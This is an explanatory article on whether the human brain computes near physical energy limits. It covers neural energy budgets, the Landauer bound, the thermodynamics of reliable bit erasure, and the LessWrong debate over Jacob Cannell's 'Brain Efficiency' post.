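# Claims that the brain computes near the physical limits of efficiency

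## What does it mean to say the brain is near a physical limit?

Some writers on artificial intelligence hold that the human brain already processes information using close to the least energy that physics allows, so no ordinary machine could do the same work with much less. Jacob Cannell, who writes on the online forum LessWrong, made the fullest case for this in January 2022. Others think the brain uses at least a million times more energy than it must. Neuroscientists have estimated how much energy each process in the brain uses, and physicists have worked out lower bounds on the heat a computer must release. The two sides still disagree, partly because they measure the brain against different limits and partly because they differ on how much computation each connection between nerve cells performs. The dispute matters in AI because it affects estimates of how far machines could outperform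 people on a given supply of power.

### What the brain spends its energy on

The brain holds about 80 billion neurons, cells that signal to one another electrically. A neuron receives signals on branching fibres called dendrites and sends signals along another fibre, the axon. Chiel, Coggan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Brain-inspired energy efficient technologies for next-generation artificial intelligence* that pumps in the cell membrane keep potassium plentiful inside the neuron and sodium scarce. This produces a steady voltage across the membrane, called the resting potential, which is often about −60 millivolts. The main pump, the sodium–potassium pump, moves three sodium ions out and two potassium ions in for each molecule of ATP it breaks down. Cells get their energy from breaking down ATP, and each molecule releases roughly 20 kT, where kT is the scale of thermal energy at a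 given temperature (about 4.3 × 10^-21 joules in the body).

When a neuron receives enough input, channels in its membrane open and sodium flows in. The voltage swings by about a tenth of a volt, then falls back as potassium flows out. This brief pulse, called a spike, travels down the axon to the synapses, the junctions with other neurons. There it can trigger the release of a chemical, most often glutamate, which crosses a narrow gap and opens channels in the receiving cell. Sodium enters that cell and changes its voltage slightly. A synaptic event is the arrival of one spike at one synapse and the response it causes. Many spikes reach a synapse without triggering any release. Afterwards, pumps must push the sodium back out of the cells, which uses most of the energy for signalling.

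Glucose supplies nearly all of the brain's fuel. *The Cost of Cortical Computation* (Lennie, 2003) estimates that the whole brain uses 77 milligrams a minute, which releases about 20 watts when burned. Most authors quote that figure, though *The metabolic costs of cognition* (Jamadar, Behler and colleagues, 2025) gives 17. Burning one molecule of glucose releases about 1,100 kT, but a cell captures only about 600 kT of that, in some 30 molecules of ATP. So 20 watts of glucose yield about 11 watts of ATP, and the rest becomes heat during the conversion. That is a good reason to use 10 watts, as Cannell does. Using 10 watts instead of 20 changes the answer by a factor of two, which hardly matters when the two sides differ by a factor of thousands or millions.

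How the brain's energy divides among its activities is harder to establish, because nobody can measure how much energy a single synapse uses in a living person. Attwell and Laughlin (2001), in *An energy budget for signaling in the grey matter of the brain*, set the pattern for later work. They estimated from anatomy and recordings how many ions cross the membrane in each process, then converted those counts to ATP use. In rodent grey matter (the tissue that holds cell bodies and synapses), they attributed 47% of the signalling energy to spikes, 34% to the effects of glutamate on receiving cells, 13% to the resting potential and 3% to recycling glutamate.

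Lennie applied the method to the human cortex, whose neurons have longer fibres and more synapses, about 17,500 each. One spike and its effects use 2.4 billion molecules of ATP, roughly half for the responses of the receiving cells and a third for driving the pulse along the axon. He then estimated how many spikes the cortex's energy supply can support. The cortex makes about 3.4 × 10^21 molecules of ATP a minute. Drugs that block the sodium-potassium pump cut energy use by about half, so the pumps use about 1.7 × 10^21. Maintaining resting potentials uses 1.3 × 10^21 of that. The remaining 0.4 × 10^21 can support 0.16 spikes a second in the average neuron, so only about one neuron in 300 can signal strongly at any moment.

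Both energy budgets overestimated the energy a spike uses. Attwell and Laughlin calculated the least sodium that a spike needs and multiplied it by four, a factor based on the squid giant axon, and Lennie used their figures. Later recordings from mammals gave a much smaller factor. Howarth, Gleeson and Attwell (2012), in *Updated energy budgets for neural computation in the neocortex and cerebellum*, used 1.24, which lowered the share of spikes in the cortex's signalling energy to 21% and raised that of synapses to 59%. The same change reduces Lennie's estimate of the energy per spike by about a quarter, but the firing rate that the cortex's energy supply can sustain rises only to about 0.2 spikes a second. A December 2025 review, *Cerebral blood flow and energy demand*, repeats the correction and adds that the budgets may have underestimated the energy used to recycle vesicles, the packets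 that hold the transmitter.

The table gives the shares, in percent. "Upkeep" means work unrelated to signalling, such as replacing proteins and moving materials along axons.

| Budget | What it covers | Spikes | Synapses | Resting potential | Upkeep |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attwell and Laughlin | rodent grey matter, signalling only | 47 | 37 | 13 | left out |
| Lennie | human cortex, all energy | 13 for spikes and synapses together | | 38 | about 48 |
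| Howarth and colleagues | rat cortex, all energy | 16 | 44 | 15 | 25 |
| Jamadar and colleagues | grey matter, all energy | 9 | 61 | 20 | 11 |

These figures come from models, and the one for upkeep is the weakest. Howarth and colleagues assumed 25%, and other estimates run up to half of the brain's energy. Their total comes to 27 micromoles of ATP per gram per minute, against 33 to 50 measured in rats. In the newest review, *Direct energy consumption by inhibitory GABAA receptors* (2026), Menzikov, Zaichenko and colleagues repeat an estimate that synapses use 80% of the brain's energy, more than any line in the table. They also suggest that some receptors at inhibitory synapses, which quiet the receiving cell, break down ATP directly. This is still a hypothesis, but if it is right, the usual budgets would need another entry, because they assume inhibition uses almost no energy. It seems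 safe to say that synapses use more energy than spikes in the cortex, and that a large part of the total goes to keeping neurons alive and ready.

Jamadar and colleagues reviewed studies that track glucose with brain scanners and concluded that goal-directed tasks raise the brain's consumption by only about 5% over rest. Regions that a task engages use more, while regions active when the mind wanders use less. In *Looking to the brain to improve energy efficiency of AI*, Toyoizumi, Lau and colleagues (2026) suggest that this steady consumption may be efficient if the processes that run during rest also help with the next task.

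Any estimate of the brain's efficiency depends on how much of its power is counted as going to computation. The extra watt or so that a person uses on a hard problem is clearly not all the power needed to solve it, but the brain's full 20 watts includes a great deal of housekeeping. Levy and Calvert (2020), in *Computation in the human cerebral cortex uses less than 0.2 watts*, define computation so narrowly that it accounts for only 0.2 watts in the cortex, while long-distance communication uses more than twenty times as much. For the same amount of computation, using their figure instead of 20 watts makes the estimated efficiency a hundred times higher, before any physical limit is considered.

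### Cannell's claim

Cannell's post, *Brain Efficiency*, covers more than energy. He names five measures for any physical machine that learns, and reaches a verdict on each:

- Energy, in operations per joule. He puts the brain at the limit for a machine of its size or within about one order of magnitude (a factor of ten) of it. A smaller machine with shorter wires could do better, by up to a few orders of magnitude.
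- Space, in operations per unit of area or volume. The brain is perhaps 10 to 100 times larger than it strictly needs to be, in part because a smaller one would struggle to shed its heat.
- Speed. Neurons are about a million times slower than computer chips. Cannell regards this as a sensible price for running a huge memory on very little power.
- Circuits, meaning the number of parts and steps that a task takes. People recognise what they see in between a tenth of a second and a second, which leaves time for only a dozen to a hundred steps. He infers that the brain uses close to the fewest steps possible, though he grants that this is hard to measure and that the brain is poor at newer tasks such as multiplying large numbers.
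- Data, or how much experience the machine needs in order to learn. Compared with the game-playing and language systems of 2021, he saw no sign that the brain is wasteful.

He leaves out a sixth, the quality of the methods and ideas that people learn.

Cannell's claim that the brain is near the physical limit of energy efficiency depends on two estimates. He estimates that axons and dendrites must lose about 1 watt to carry their signals reliably, or perhaps 0.1 watts with less reliability. He also estimates that all the synapses together need another 0.1 to 1 watt, treating each synaptic event as a multiplication of roughly 8-bit precision, which in his model needs about 100,000 charge carriers. Compared with the brain's supply of 10 watts, these figures leave little room for improvement. Both estimates depend on contested assumptions, the first about how much energy a wire must lose and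 the second about what a synapse does.

Cannell concludes that the brain is "about as efficient as any conventional learning machine" could be with the same 10 watts, the same limits on cooling and a human lifetime of experience. He uses "conventional" to mean irreversible computing, in which a device discards information and signal energy at each step, as brains and today's chips do. He does not deny that more exotic machines could in theory do better, but he thinks them impractical.

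### Four limits

The word "limit" has had at least four meanings in this debate, and a brain can be close to one of these limits while very far from another.

The lowest limit is the thermodynamic minimum, which applies to any device. Erasing one bit of information must release at least about 3 × 10^-21 joules at body temperature, an amount called the Landauer bound. The bound applies only to erasure, so a reversible computer, which keeps or undoes its intermediate results and recovers its signal energy, could in principle use less energy than this per operation. Levy and Calvert compare the brain with the thermodynamic minimum when they remark that a neuron's computation uses 10^8 times more energy than the best possible.

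A bit that carries only the Landauer energy is useless in practice because thermal noise leaves it wrong about half the time, so a reliable irreversible device has to use some multiple of the bound at every step. Cannell applies this to wires, treating a wire as a row of segments about a nanometre long. He assumes that each segment uses up to one electronvolt (1.6 × 10^-19 joules, over fifty times the Landauer bound) for every bit that passes, which comes to about 100 femtojoules (10^-13 joules) per bit per millimetre. His critics accept that reliability takes extra energy, but deny that a wire has to use that energy again at every nanometre.

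Another limit is the minimum energy that a device built like a neuron can use. A neuron signals by letting sodium through its membrane, so it must let in at least enough to change the voltage. The spike of a cortical neuron is efficient by this standard. Howarth and colleagues used a sodium excess factor of 1.24, meaning that 1.24 times the minimum amount of sodium enters during a spike.

Lennie gives the average human cortical neuron 100 millimetres of axon within the cortex, counting all the branches, with a thickness of 0.3 micrometres. A membrane stores charge like a capacitor, at about one microfarad per square centimetre, so changing the voltage of the whole axon by 0.1 volts takes at least 6 × 10^8 sodium ions. The pumps need 2 × 10^8 molecules of ATP to remove them. With the extra 24%, the pulse uses about 2 × 10^-11 joules, some seven billion times the Landauer bound, and it carries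 a few bits at most. The axon delivers the pulse to about 17,500 synapses, but the energy per synapse is still about 400,000 times the bound.

A spike's energy use is within a quarter of the minimum that a neuron's design permits, but billions of times the thermodynamic minimum. Neuroscientists who call spikes efficient are usually making the first comparison. The physicist David Wolpert was making the second when he told the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy that he expected sending a single bit along an axon to be very far from the theoretical limits (*A conversation with Professor David Wolpert*, 2020).

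The last kind of limit is a Pareto frontier, the set of designs that cannot improve on one measure without getting worse on another. For example, the neuroscientist Zahid Padamsey explained in Quanta Magazine's *How Much Energy Does It Take To Think?* that a neuron would send the most information per second at about 250 spikes a second, but the most information per molecule of ATP at fewer than ten. Neither rate is better on both measures. Real neurons average about four spikes a second.

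A frontier also depends on which designs are being compared, so claims that sound alike can differ in scope. Laughlin and Sejnowski (2003) write in *Communication in Neuronal Networks* that evolution has optimised the cortex within geometric, biophysical and energy constraints. This claim covers only brains that living tissue can form. Cannell's claim that the brain is near the Pareto frontier for practical 10-watt computers is wider, because it also covers every machine that engineers could plausibly build. Evidence for the narrower claim, such as the energy efficiency of spikes, only weakly supports the wider one, because a machine that did not push sodium through membranes might still do far better.

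### How the dispute ran

In late 2021 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has argued for many years that advanced AI could destroy humanity, remarked that the brain uses vastly more energy than thermodynamics requires. Cannell's post followed in January 2022 and drew little detailed criticism for more than a year. In April 2023 another LessWrong user, who admired the analysis but admitted being unable to check it, announced a *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency*, and Cannell offered to match the money. The organiser promised to reward entries that engaged seriously with the technical claims and moved the debate forward, whichever side was right.

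Yudkowsky objected in the comments that a synaptic event involves about 10,000 molecules of transmitter and thousands of ions, all of which the cells must then pump back, and that every one of those steps is thermodynamically irreversible. He asked how this could be within three orders of magnitude of the best possible efficiency. Cannell answered that a synapse does far more than pass on one bit. He said it reads a stored weight, multiplies the incoming signal by it and updates the weight, and that multiplying with noisy charge carriers requires a great many of them. Yudkowsky replied that none of these functions explained a 10,000-fold redundancy. Cannell conceded that a synapse's energy use would be absurdly high if it handled only a single bit, and his case depends on the synapse working as a multiplier.

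Others complained that the scope of the claim kept changing. When Cannell listed his central points, one commenter noted that none of them contained the word "brain", and he then added two, including the statement about the Pareto frontier. The forum user DaemonicSigil had already written a critique, which the organiser at first saw as a retreat to the weaker point that exotic reversible computers might beat the limits. Steven Byrnes, who also writes on AI risk, thought that parts of the energy argument were wrong but that this mattered little in practice.

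In July 2023, after more than a hundred technical comments, the *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* named four winners of $150 each: DaemonicSigil, Byrnes, Ege Erdil and spxtr. Eli Tyre, Cannell and the organiser put up the money. The organiser, a self-described layman, chose the winners for bringing new and substantive technical arguments, so the prizes were not a ruling that the critics had won. DaemonicSigil had calculated the time and energy needed to erase a bit. Byrnes had compared the standard equations for electrical wires with Cannell's model of a wire as a row of segments. Erdil had repeatedly asked both sides to say exactly where they differed, and was the first to propose testing Cannell's figure on a real cable. The forum user spxtr worked through the example of 100 metres of coaxial cable and found a loss per bit far below the supposed minimum.

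The organiser, who had once given a talk on Cannell's view, became much more sceptical of it. They now thought that modelling the wire as a row of tiny segments that each dissipate energy was "likely invalid", but still found many of Cannell's points about the trade-offs in designing brains and computers sensible and important.

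## How much energy must it take to erase a bit reliably?

Cannell doubts that any ordinary machine can get near the Landauer bound. He thinks erasing a bit quickly and reliably takes about one electronvolt, over fifty times the bound, and much of his argument that the brain has little room to improve starts from that number. The debate is about whether reliability multiplies the energy required, since hardly anyone disputes the bound.

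### Where the bound comes from

A one-bit memory can be modeled as a particle that sits in either of two dips in an energy landscape, called wells, with a barrier between them. The left well stands for 0 and the right well for 1. Heat constantly jostles the particle, so within its well it moves among some large number, W, of microscopic arrangements. If the bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, the particle has 2W possible arrangements. Erasing the bit means forcing the particle into one chosen well, say the left, wherever it started, which leaves only W arrangements.

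Entropy is k times the natural logarithm of the number of arrangements, where k is Boltzmann's constant, so erasing the bit lowers the memory's entropy by k ln(2W) − k ln(W), which equals k ln 2. Total entropy cannot fall, so the surroundings must gain at least k ln 2, which at temperature T requires them to absorb at least kT ln 2 of heat. This bound does not depend on W, so it is the same whatever the memory is made of. The physicist Rolf Landauer published the principle in 1961. *Landauer Principle and Thermodynamics of Computation* (Chattopadhyay, Misra and colleagues, 2025) gives the bound at room temperature as 0.018 electronvolts. By the same counting, resetting the six-well memory described in an article in the review *Inference* would release at least kT ln 6, or about 1.8 kT.

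The bound, kT ln 2, applies to the heat averaged over both possible starting values of the bit. Anyone who knows that a bit is already 0 can reset it to 0 by doing nothing, but a circuit that overwrites a bit without reading it must use a procedure that works from either value. The explainer *Deconfusing Landauer's Principle* covers this point at length, and it helps answer a more radical objection. A critical essay, also in Inference, argues that Landauer miscounted, because a memory is in exactly one state both before and after erasure, so its thermodynamic entropy never drops. That would be a good reason to expect no heat if the eraser could act on the bit's actual value. The argument is weaker for a procedure that treats every bit alike, and experiments have detected this heat.

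*Wiping data will cost you energy* (Johnston, 2012) describes the first such measurement, made by Eric Lutz, Sergio Ciliberto and their colleagues. Their bit was a silica bead two micrometres across, in water. A laser switched rapidly between two points to create two traps, and the bead began in either trap with equal probability. The team lowered the barrier between the traps, tilted the energy landscape so that the bead drifted to the chosen side, and raised the barrier again. A high-speed camera tracked the bead, and from its motion they calculated the heat it gave to the water. They repeated the erasure hundreds of times and varied how long it took, from about 5 to 40 seconds. The average heat came closer to kT ln 2 as the erasure took longer.

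### Cannell's one electronvolt

Forty seconds per bit is too slow for a computer or a brain. In *Brain Efficiency*, Cannell argues that kT ln 2 applies only to a device that has unlimited time or fails half the time. Thermal noise can flip a bit by carrying a particle over the energy barrier that holds it in place. The chance of this is roughly the Boltzmann factor, exp(−E/kT), where E is the height of the barrier. If that chance is one half, E is kT ln 2. A more reliable bit needs a higher barrier, and Cannell assumes that the machine loses all of that energy whenever it changes the bit.

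Others have made similar arguments. Landauer's own paper calculates that if the eraser tilts the wells by an energy 2A and lets the particle settle, the particle still ends up on the wrong side with a probability of about exp(−2A/kT). The engineers Victor Zhirnov and Ralph Cavin, who studied how far transistors can shrink, derived minimum bit energies from the same factor, and Cannell reads Cavin's as around 1 electronvolt. Michael Frank, who has long worked on reversible computing, has written that any reliable irreversible device at room temperature must dissipate about 1 electronvolt, or 40 kT, per operation.

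In the counting argument, kT ln 2 is an amount of heat, but in the barrier argument it is the height of an energy barrier, and nothing so far shows that this height equals the heat lost. A procedure that leaves the particle equally likely to be in either well has erased nothing, so its minimum heat is zero, and the match with Landauer's formula at 50% error is an algebraic coincidence.

Cannell's error rates also need correcting. The table compares his three figures with the plain Boltzmann factor at 300 kelvin and with a variant that has an extra ln 2 in the exponent.

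| Bit energy | Cannell's error rate | exp(−E/kT) | exp(−E/(kT ln 2)) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 eV | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.33 |
| 0.1 eV | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.004 |
| 1 eV | 10^-25 | 2 × 10^-17 | 6 × 10^-25 |

No single formula gives all three. The first two look like loosely rounded Boltzmann factors. For example, 0.018 electronvolts, which rounds to 0.02, gives almost exactly 0.49 at room temperature. The third is off by more than seven orders of magnitude, most likely because he divided by kT ln 2 instead of kT.

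The mistake matters for chips. At Cannell's error rate of 10^-25, his imagined processor, with 10^10 transistors that each switch 10^9 times a second, would make about one error in two weeks. With the Boltzmann factor, it would make more than a hundred errors a second. Restoring his error rate would take a barrier of about 58 kT, or 1.5 electronvolts. So if the barrier argument were sound, the energy required would be about 50% higher than Cannell claimed.

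### What a slow erasure gives back

DaemonicSigil (2023), in *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, replied that the barrier argument conflates the energy that represents a bit, or holds it in place, with the energy that turns into heat when the bit is erased. In the part of Frank's paper that Cannell relied on, Frank temporarily assumes that the two are equal. Later in the paper, he explains that a device can recover some of the energy used to represent the bit.

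A slow erasure in the double well shows how they differ. Suppose the barrier is 40 kT high and the particle is equally likely to be on either side.

1. Lower the barrier until thermal noise can carry the particle across freely. This takes almost no energy, because the particle is hardly ever on top of the barrier.
2. Tilt the landscape by gradually raising the right-hand well to a height E, say 40 kT. Lifting the well costs energy only while the particle is in it, and the particle has time to leave. Its chance of being there is 1/2 at the start, 27% once the well has risen by kT, and under 1% by 5 kT.
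3. Raise the barrier, which locks the particle in on the left.
4. Remove the tilt. The right-hand well is now almost certainly empty, so it comes down for free.

The average energy spent in step 2 is the sum, over the whole climb, of each small rise multiplied by the chance that the particle is there to feel it:

∫₀^E dx / (1 + exp(x/kT)) = kT ln 2 − kT ln(1 + exp(−E/kT))

When E is 40 kT, the last term is about 4 × 10^-18 kT, and the chance that the bit ends up wrong is also about 4 × 10^-18. The heat is only 0.69 kT, even though the wall and the tilt are each 40 kT high.

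If the tilt is sudden instead, a particle that starts on the right is raised to 40 kT before it escapes, and it loses that energy as heat when it falls to the left. Half of the particles start on the right, so the average loss is 20 kT, about half an electronvolt. Cannell's number is roughly right for a device that erases bits this way.

Imperfect erasure has a minimum too. Open Philanthropy's interview with David Wolpert contains the general rule, which is that the least heat equals kT times the drop in entropy, whether the operation is exact or noisy. An erasure that fails with probability e leaves behind some uncertainty,

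h(e) = −e ln e − (1 − e) ln(1 − e),

measured in nats, units in which one bit is ln 2. The minimum heat is therefore kT(ln 2 − h(e)). The four steps above reach it exactly if they go slowly enough. When the tilt stops at height E, the failure rate is e = 1/(1 + exp(E/kT)), and in step 4 the few particles stuck on the wrong side hand back e × E on average. Subtracting that from the cost of step 2 gives kT(ln 2 − h(e)) with nothing left over.

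The minimum heat is zero for an erasure that fails half the time, 0.37 kT for a failure rate of one in ten, 0.64 kT for one in a hundred, and 0.69 kT for one in 10^15. Going from 99% to near-perfect reliability adds about 9% to the minimum heat, far less than a factor of fifty.

### What speed costs

The discussion so far assumes that the bit is erased slowly. Erasing it faster releases extra heat, and drag on a particle illustrates roughly how much. Pulling a particle a distance d through a fluid in time t takes a force proportional to its speed, so friction releases about kT × d²/(Dt) of heat, which doubles when the time is halved. Here D is the particle's diffusion coefficient, a measure of how easily it moves.

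The silica bead has a D of roughly a quarter of a square micrometre per second. If its two traps were a micrometre apart, drag would add up to about 0.8 kT to a 5-second erasure and 0.1 kT to a 40-second one, which fits the team's finding that only slow erasures came close to the bound. Smaller things move much more easily, so a sodium ion that crosses ten nanometres of water in a millisecond, about the duration of a spike, loses less than a ten-thousandth of kT to drag. Crossing in a nanosecond would raise the loss to near 80 kT, though electrons in silicon move far more freely than ions in water.

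So the need for speed is a weak reason to assume that the brain must use an electronvolt to erase each bit. The brain works in milliseconds, and on that timescale a molecular memory could in principle come very close to the Landauer bound. Speed is a better reason to assume this for chips, depending on the device.

Drag on the particle is only part of a real design, though. *Designing the Optimal Bit* (2017) studies a particle in a double well that must stay in its well for a specified long time on average, but also be resettable within a specified short time. The study searches for the barrier height, friction and control settings that meet both requirements with the least energy. Higher friction helps hold the bit in place but also slows its erasure.

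### Cannell's rejoinders

One of Cannell's objections to the slow erasure was that kT ln 2 is the average energy over many bits, while a logic circuit must reliably erase a particular bit at a particular moment. He said the average is no use to an engineer if the procedure succeeds only three times in four.

He is right that averages can hide failures, but in the calculation that won DaemonicSigil a share of the prize, the chance of failure falls to within 10^-15 of zero on every erasure. The heat varies more. Physics World reports that in repeated experiments it follows a bell curve, and that any given erasure may release much more than the bound. A spike of heat could conceivably upset a tiny device, but it has no meaningful effect on total power use, which is summed over an enormous number of erasures and is what the argument about the brain concerns.

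A cruder scheme, also raised in the comments, spreads the energy needed for reliability over many bits. It groups 100 bits and gives every combination except all zeros an extra energy of 50 kT + 100 kT ln 2. Left to settle, the bits all end up at zero with the same reliability as a single bit with a 50 kT gap, and the total energy is about 119 kT, or 1.2 kT per bit. Cannell replied that bits which can only be erased a hundred at a time are not really a hundred bits. That is a fair objection to the scheme as a memory design, but it doesn't apply to the four-step erasure, which erases a single bit on its own.

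His other, more fundamental objection was that a 40 kT wall consists of other particles, which need stable positions of their own. Moving the wall therefore amounts to moving another bit, and the machine must either keep track of that bit, which makes it a reversible computer, or spend 40 kT of energy to erase it. In his preferred analogy, a standing domino needs about 40 kT of stability to survive constant shaking, and standing it up again after it falls takes at least that much energy.

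DaemonicSigil answered that the wall moves the same way on every cycle, whatever the bit was, so its motion carries no information and leaves nothing to erase. They imagined a spinning wheel with electric charges fixed around its rim, which raise and lower the wells as they pass. The wheel loses only the energy it gives to the particle, which averages kT ln 2 if the wheel turns slowly. If moving a wall always created a new bit, Landauer's own erasure would have the same problem. DaemonicSigil seems clearly right on the physics, because entropy depends on how many states are possible, and a part that moves on a fixed schedule adds none.

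Frank later joined the discussion and explained that his figure of 1 electronvolt applied to conventional designs, which erase a bit by throwing away its signal energy. He said cleverer procedures can in theory get closer to kT ln 2, generally by taking longer. He added that most analyses of those procedures leave out the energy needed to run the control mechanism, which can be substantial. Chattopadhyay and colleagues also note that practical erasures release much more heat than the bound, though recent experiments have come close to it.

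By then the two sides disagreed less than the tone of the thread suggested. DaemonicSigil agreed that a machine that loses all its signal energy needs about an electronvolt per bit, and Cannell agreed that he should say "limits for conventional computation". Cannell counts any scheme that recovers signal energy as at least partly reversible, so he considers the slow erasure outside his claim. His position is consistent, but it means that his figure applies to a familiar way of building machines and is no longer a thermodynamic limit.

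The best support for Cannell comes from a result that neither side relied on. In *Refining Landauer's Stack*, Wimsatt, Boyd and colleagues (2020) studied erasure under time-symmetric control, meaning a sequence of pushes that looks the same when run backwards. The simplest example is tilting the wells and then untilting them without changing the barrier. They found that reliable erasure then takes far more energy than Landauer's bound, and that the energy required grows without limit as the error rate approaches zero.

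If the sequence of steps is the same forwards and backwards, a film of the particle going from 1 to 0, played in reverse, shows something the same device could do by chance. The device moves the particle from 1 to 0 almost always and from 0 to 1 with probability e, and thermodynamics requires at least kT ln(1/e) of heat to sustain that ratio. Only half the bits start at 1, so the minimum average heat is half that. At an error rate of 2 × 10^-17, it is about 19 kT, almost exactly the heat released by the sudden tilt. The four-step erasure avoids this minimum because its sequence is different in reverse. Run backwards, it would tilt the wells, lower the barrier, remove the tilt and raise the barrier again, which scrambles the bit.

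Wimsatt and colleagues conclude that engineers should develop time-asymmetric controls. Living cells probably can't use such controls as easily, at least at the level of single molecules. A protein that changes shape when it breaks down ATP runs on a steady chemical supply, and nothing outside it lowers and raises barriers on a schedule. It moves forwards reliably only because each step gives up a lot of energy. The 20 kT from one ATP keeps backward steps to about one in 500 million. For such proteins, about half an electronvolt is a reasonable estimate of the energy needed for a reliable step, and Cannell's yardstick is too high by perhaps a factor of two. For a device whose control runs on a schedule and loses little energy itself, the minimum stays close to kT ln 2 however reliable the bit has to be.

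## How far is the brain's power use from the Landauer bound?

At body temperature, 310 kelvin, the Landauer bound is 2.97 × 10^-21 joules per bit. Dividing the brain's 20 watts by that number gives 6.7 × 10^21, the most bits the brain could erase per second. Nobody knows how many it actually erases, so nobody knows how close it comes to that limit. Besides Levy and Calvert's factor of 10^8, published estimates of how far the brain's power use exceeds the bound include factors of half a million and 1.26. The estimates differ mostly because the writers assume the brain does different amounts of computation.

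### The sum

Estimates usually count each synaptic event as one operation. If 10^14 to 10^15 synapses each receive about one spike a second, each event uses 2 × 10^-13 to 2 × 10^-14 joules, including all the brain's upkeep. That is 67 million to 6.7 million times the Landauer bound. *More than MACs* (2025) gives 3.5 to 35 trillion synaptic operations per joule, or about 3 × 10^-13 to 3 × 10^-14 joules each. Both estimates use the same method, so their agreement is a check only on the inputs.

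Kopel (2026), in *Does a label survive the loop?*, instead calculates that at the Landauer bound, the brain's 20 watts would be enough to rewrite one bit at every synapse 7 million to 70 million times a second.

All of this assumes that an event erases a single bit. The general formula is

gap = P ÷ (R × b × kT ln 2)

where P is the power, R the number of synaptic events a second and b the number of erasures in each event. Perrier's *Watts-Per-Intelligence* (2025) has the same relation for any computer, with the gap as an "overhead factor" that multiplies the least possible energy. Nobody can work out the factor without first counting the erasures.

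The estimated gap depends on the choice of b, as two published estimates show. In his 2021 post *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky said the brain's computation is about half a million times less efficient than the thermodynamic limit. Ma and Guo (2025), in *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain*, put the brain's computing and communication at 1.26 times the limit. The table gives the gap for a 20-watt brain and marks both estimates.

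| Erasures per event | Gap at 10^14 events a second | Gap at 10^15 events a second | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67 million | 6.7 million | |
| 13 | 5.2 million | 520,000 | Yudkowsky, at the higher event rate |
| 130 | 520,000 | 52,000 | Yudkowsky, at the lower event rate |
| 10,000 | 6,700 | 670 | |
| 800,000 | 84 | 8.4 | Ma and Guo, at the higher event rate |
| 8 million | 8.4 | below 1, so impossible | Ma and Guo, at the lower event rate |

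Ma and Guo's rows show 8.4 instead of 1.26 because they compare the bound with 3 watts rather than 20 watts. The correct row depends on what a synapse does each time it is used.

Measurements on single cells can be compared with the Landauer bound by counting the information that a cell conveys. *Brain activity and cognition*, a 2015 paper, cites work on blowflies that found a use of about 5 × 10^-14 joules per bit of visual information, about 17 million times the bound. The paper equates this with 10^4 molecules of ATP, which would be about 300,000 times the bound, so one of the two figures must be wrong. By either figure, a fly's visual cells use far more energy per bit than the bound requires.

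### Yudkowsky's half a million

Yudkowsky's reason was the ion pumping that he later raised against Cannell. He concluded that the brain is about two millionths as efficient as ATP synthase, the enzyme that makes ATP. This comparison mixes two kinds of efficiency. For ATP synthase, efficiency is the share of energy that remains usable after conversion. The brain's figure compares its energy use with the minimum needed for a certain amount of computing, and Yudkowsky does not specify that amount in the passage.

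Yudkowsky's figure implies a minimum power of one half-millionth of 20 watts, or 40 microwatts. At the Landauer bound, that is enough for about 1.3 × 10^16 bit erasures a second, or 13 to 130 per synaptic event. For comparison, overwriting an 8-bit number erases 8 bits, and a present-day digital circuit erases about 512 bits when it multiplies two such numbers. The figure therefore allows for a synapse doing rather more than passing on a single bit. If a synapse did only that, the gap would be in the tens of millions.

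In *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom*, Cannell repeated that synapses are multipliers and added that most of the energy goes to wiring. His point about multipliers is an argument for moving down the table to more erasures, but even at 10,000 erasures per event the brain would still be hundreds or thousands of times above the bound. His point about wiring doesn't change the table, because it concerns how much energy a wire must lose, not how many bits the brain erases.

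### How to get 1.26

Ma and Guo model the brain as nested groups of neurons, which they call neural spheres, whose repeating patterns of activity store memories. Their figure comes from four steps:

1. Count the patterns that 86 billion neurons with 5,000 synapses each could hold. This gives a storage capacity of 7.5 × 10^18 bytes, or 6 × 10^19 bits.
2. Assume that the brain works through all of it every 50 milliseconds. An operation on double-precision numbers, which take 64 bits each, involves two inputs and one output, or 192 bits. The brain then performs 6.24 × 10^18 operations a second.
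3. Assume that each operation erases 128 bits. At the Landauer bound, that takes 2.37 watts.
4. Compare this with the 3 watts or so that they allot to computing and communication, citing Lennie. The ratio is 1.26, which they describe as 79% efficiency.

The double-precision operations have no effect on the answer. Dividing by 192 bits and then multiplying by 128 leaves two thirds, so the calculation is equivalent to assuming that the brain erases two thirds of its storage capacity twenty times a second. The result therefore depends almost entirely on the capacity.

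Ma and Guo calculate the capacity by assuming that neurons can distinguish moments one Planck time apart (5.4 × 10^-44 seconds), which they take as the physical limit. A neuron whose voltage fades over 20 milliseconds then has about 4 × 10^41 distinguishable moments at which an input could arrive, so the timing of one input carries 138 bits. It would carry about four bits at a resolution of one millisecond, roughly the width of a spike. Ma and Guo say that the biological resolution is unknown and may lie between attoseconds and picoseconds (10^-18 to 10^-12 seconds), which is at least a billion times shorter than a spike.

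They also give a conservative capacity of 8.24 × 10^15 bytes, which assumes that the groups of neurons are added together instead of nested. The same steps then give 2.6 milliwatts and a gap of about 1,150-fold. Their second way of counting operations, which treats each synapse's input to a spike as one operation, gives at most 1.7 × 10^18 operations a second. That would require every neuron to fire 2,000 times a second, compared with Lennie's average of 0.16 for the cortex.

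Ma and Guo seem wrong to take the closeness of 2.37 watts to 3 as support for their model. A result above 3 watts would have ruled the model out, but a result below it shows only that the model doesn't break the bound, and a different time resolution would have given a different number. A journal article with the same figures, *Highly energy-efficient information-handling dynamics of the brain*, calls the 2.37 watts "merely a rough reference" but still concludes that the brain has almost reached its limit.

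### The bound as a ceiling

Joseph Carlsmith used the same division in Open Philanthropy's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020) to estimate how much computing power would be enough. He measured it in FLOP/s, the number of arithmetic operations per second on numbers stored in a form of scientific notation. One of his four approaches, the "limit method", starts from the most bits that the brain could erase.

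If every FLOP erases at least one bit, a 20-watt machine at body temperature can perform at most about 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s. The limit is about 10^21 if each FLOP erases 8 bits, as it might with 8-bit numbers, and about 10^19 if each erases 512, as a present-day digital multiplication does. Counting ATP molecules gives a similar limit. The brain uses at most about 2 × 10^20 of them a second, and Paul Christiano, an adviser to Open Philanthropy, was very confident that it needs at least ten for any operation equivalent to a FLOP, which implies a limit of 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s.

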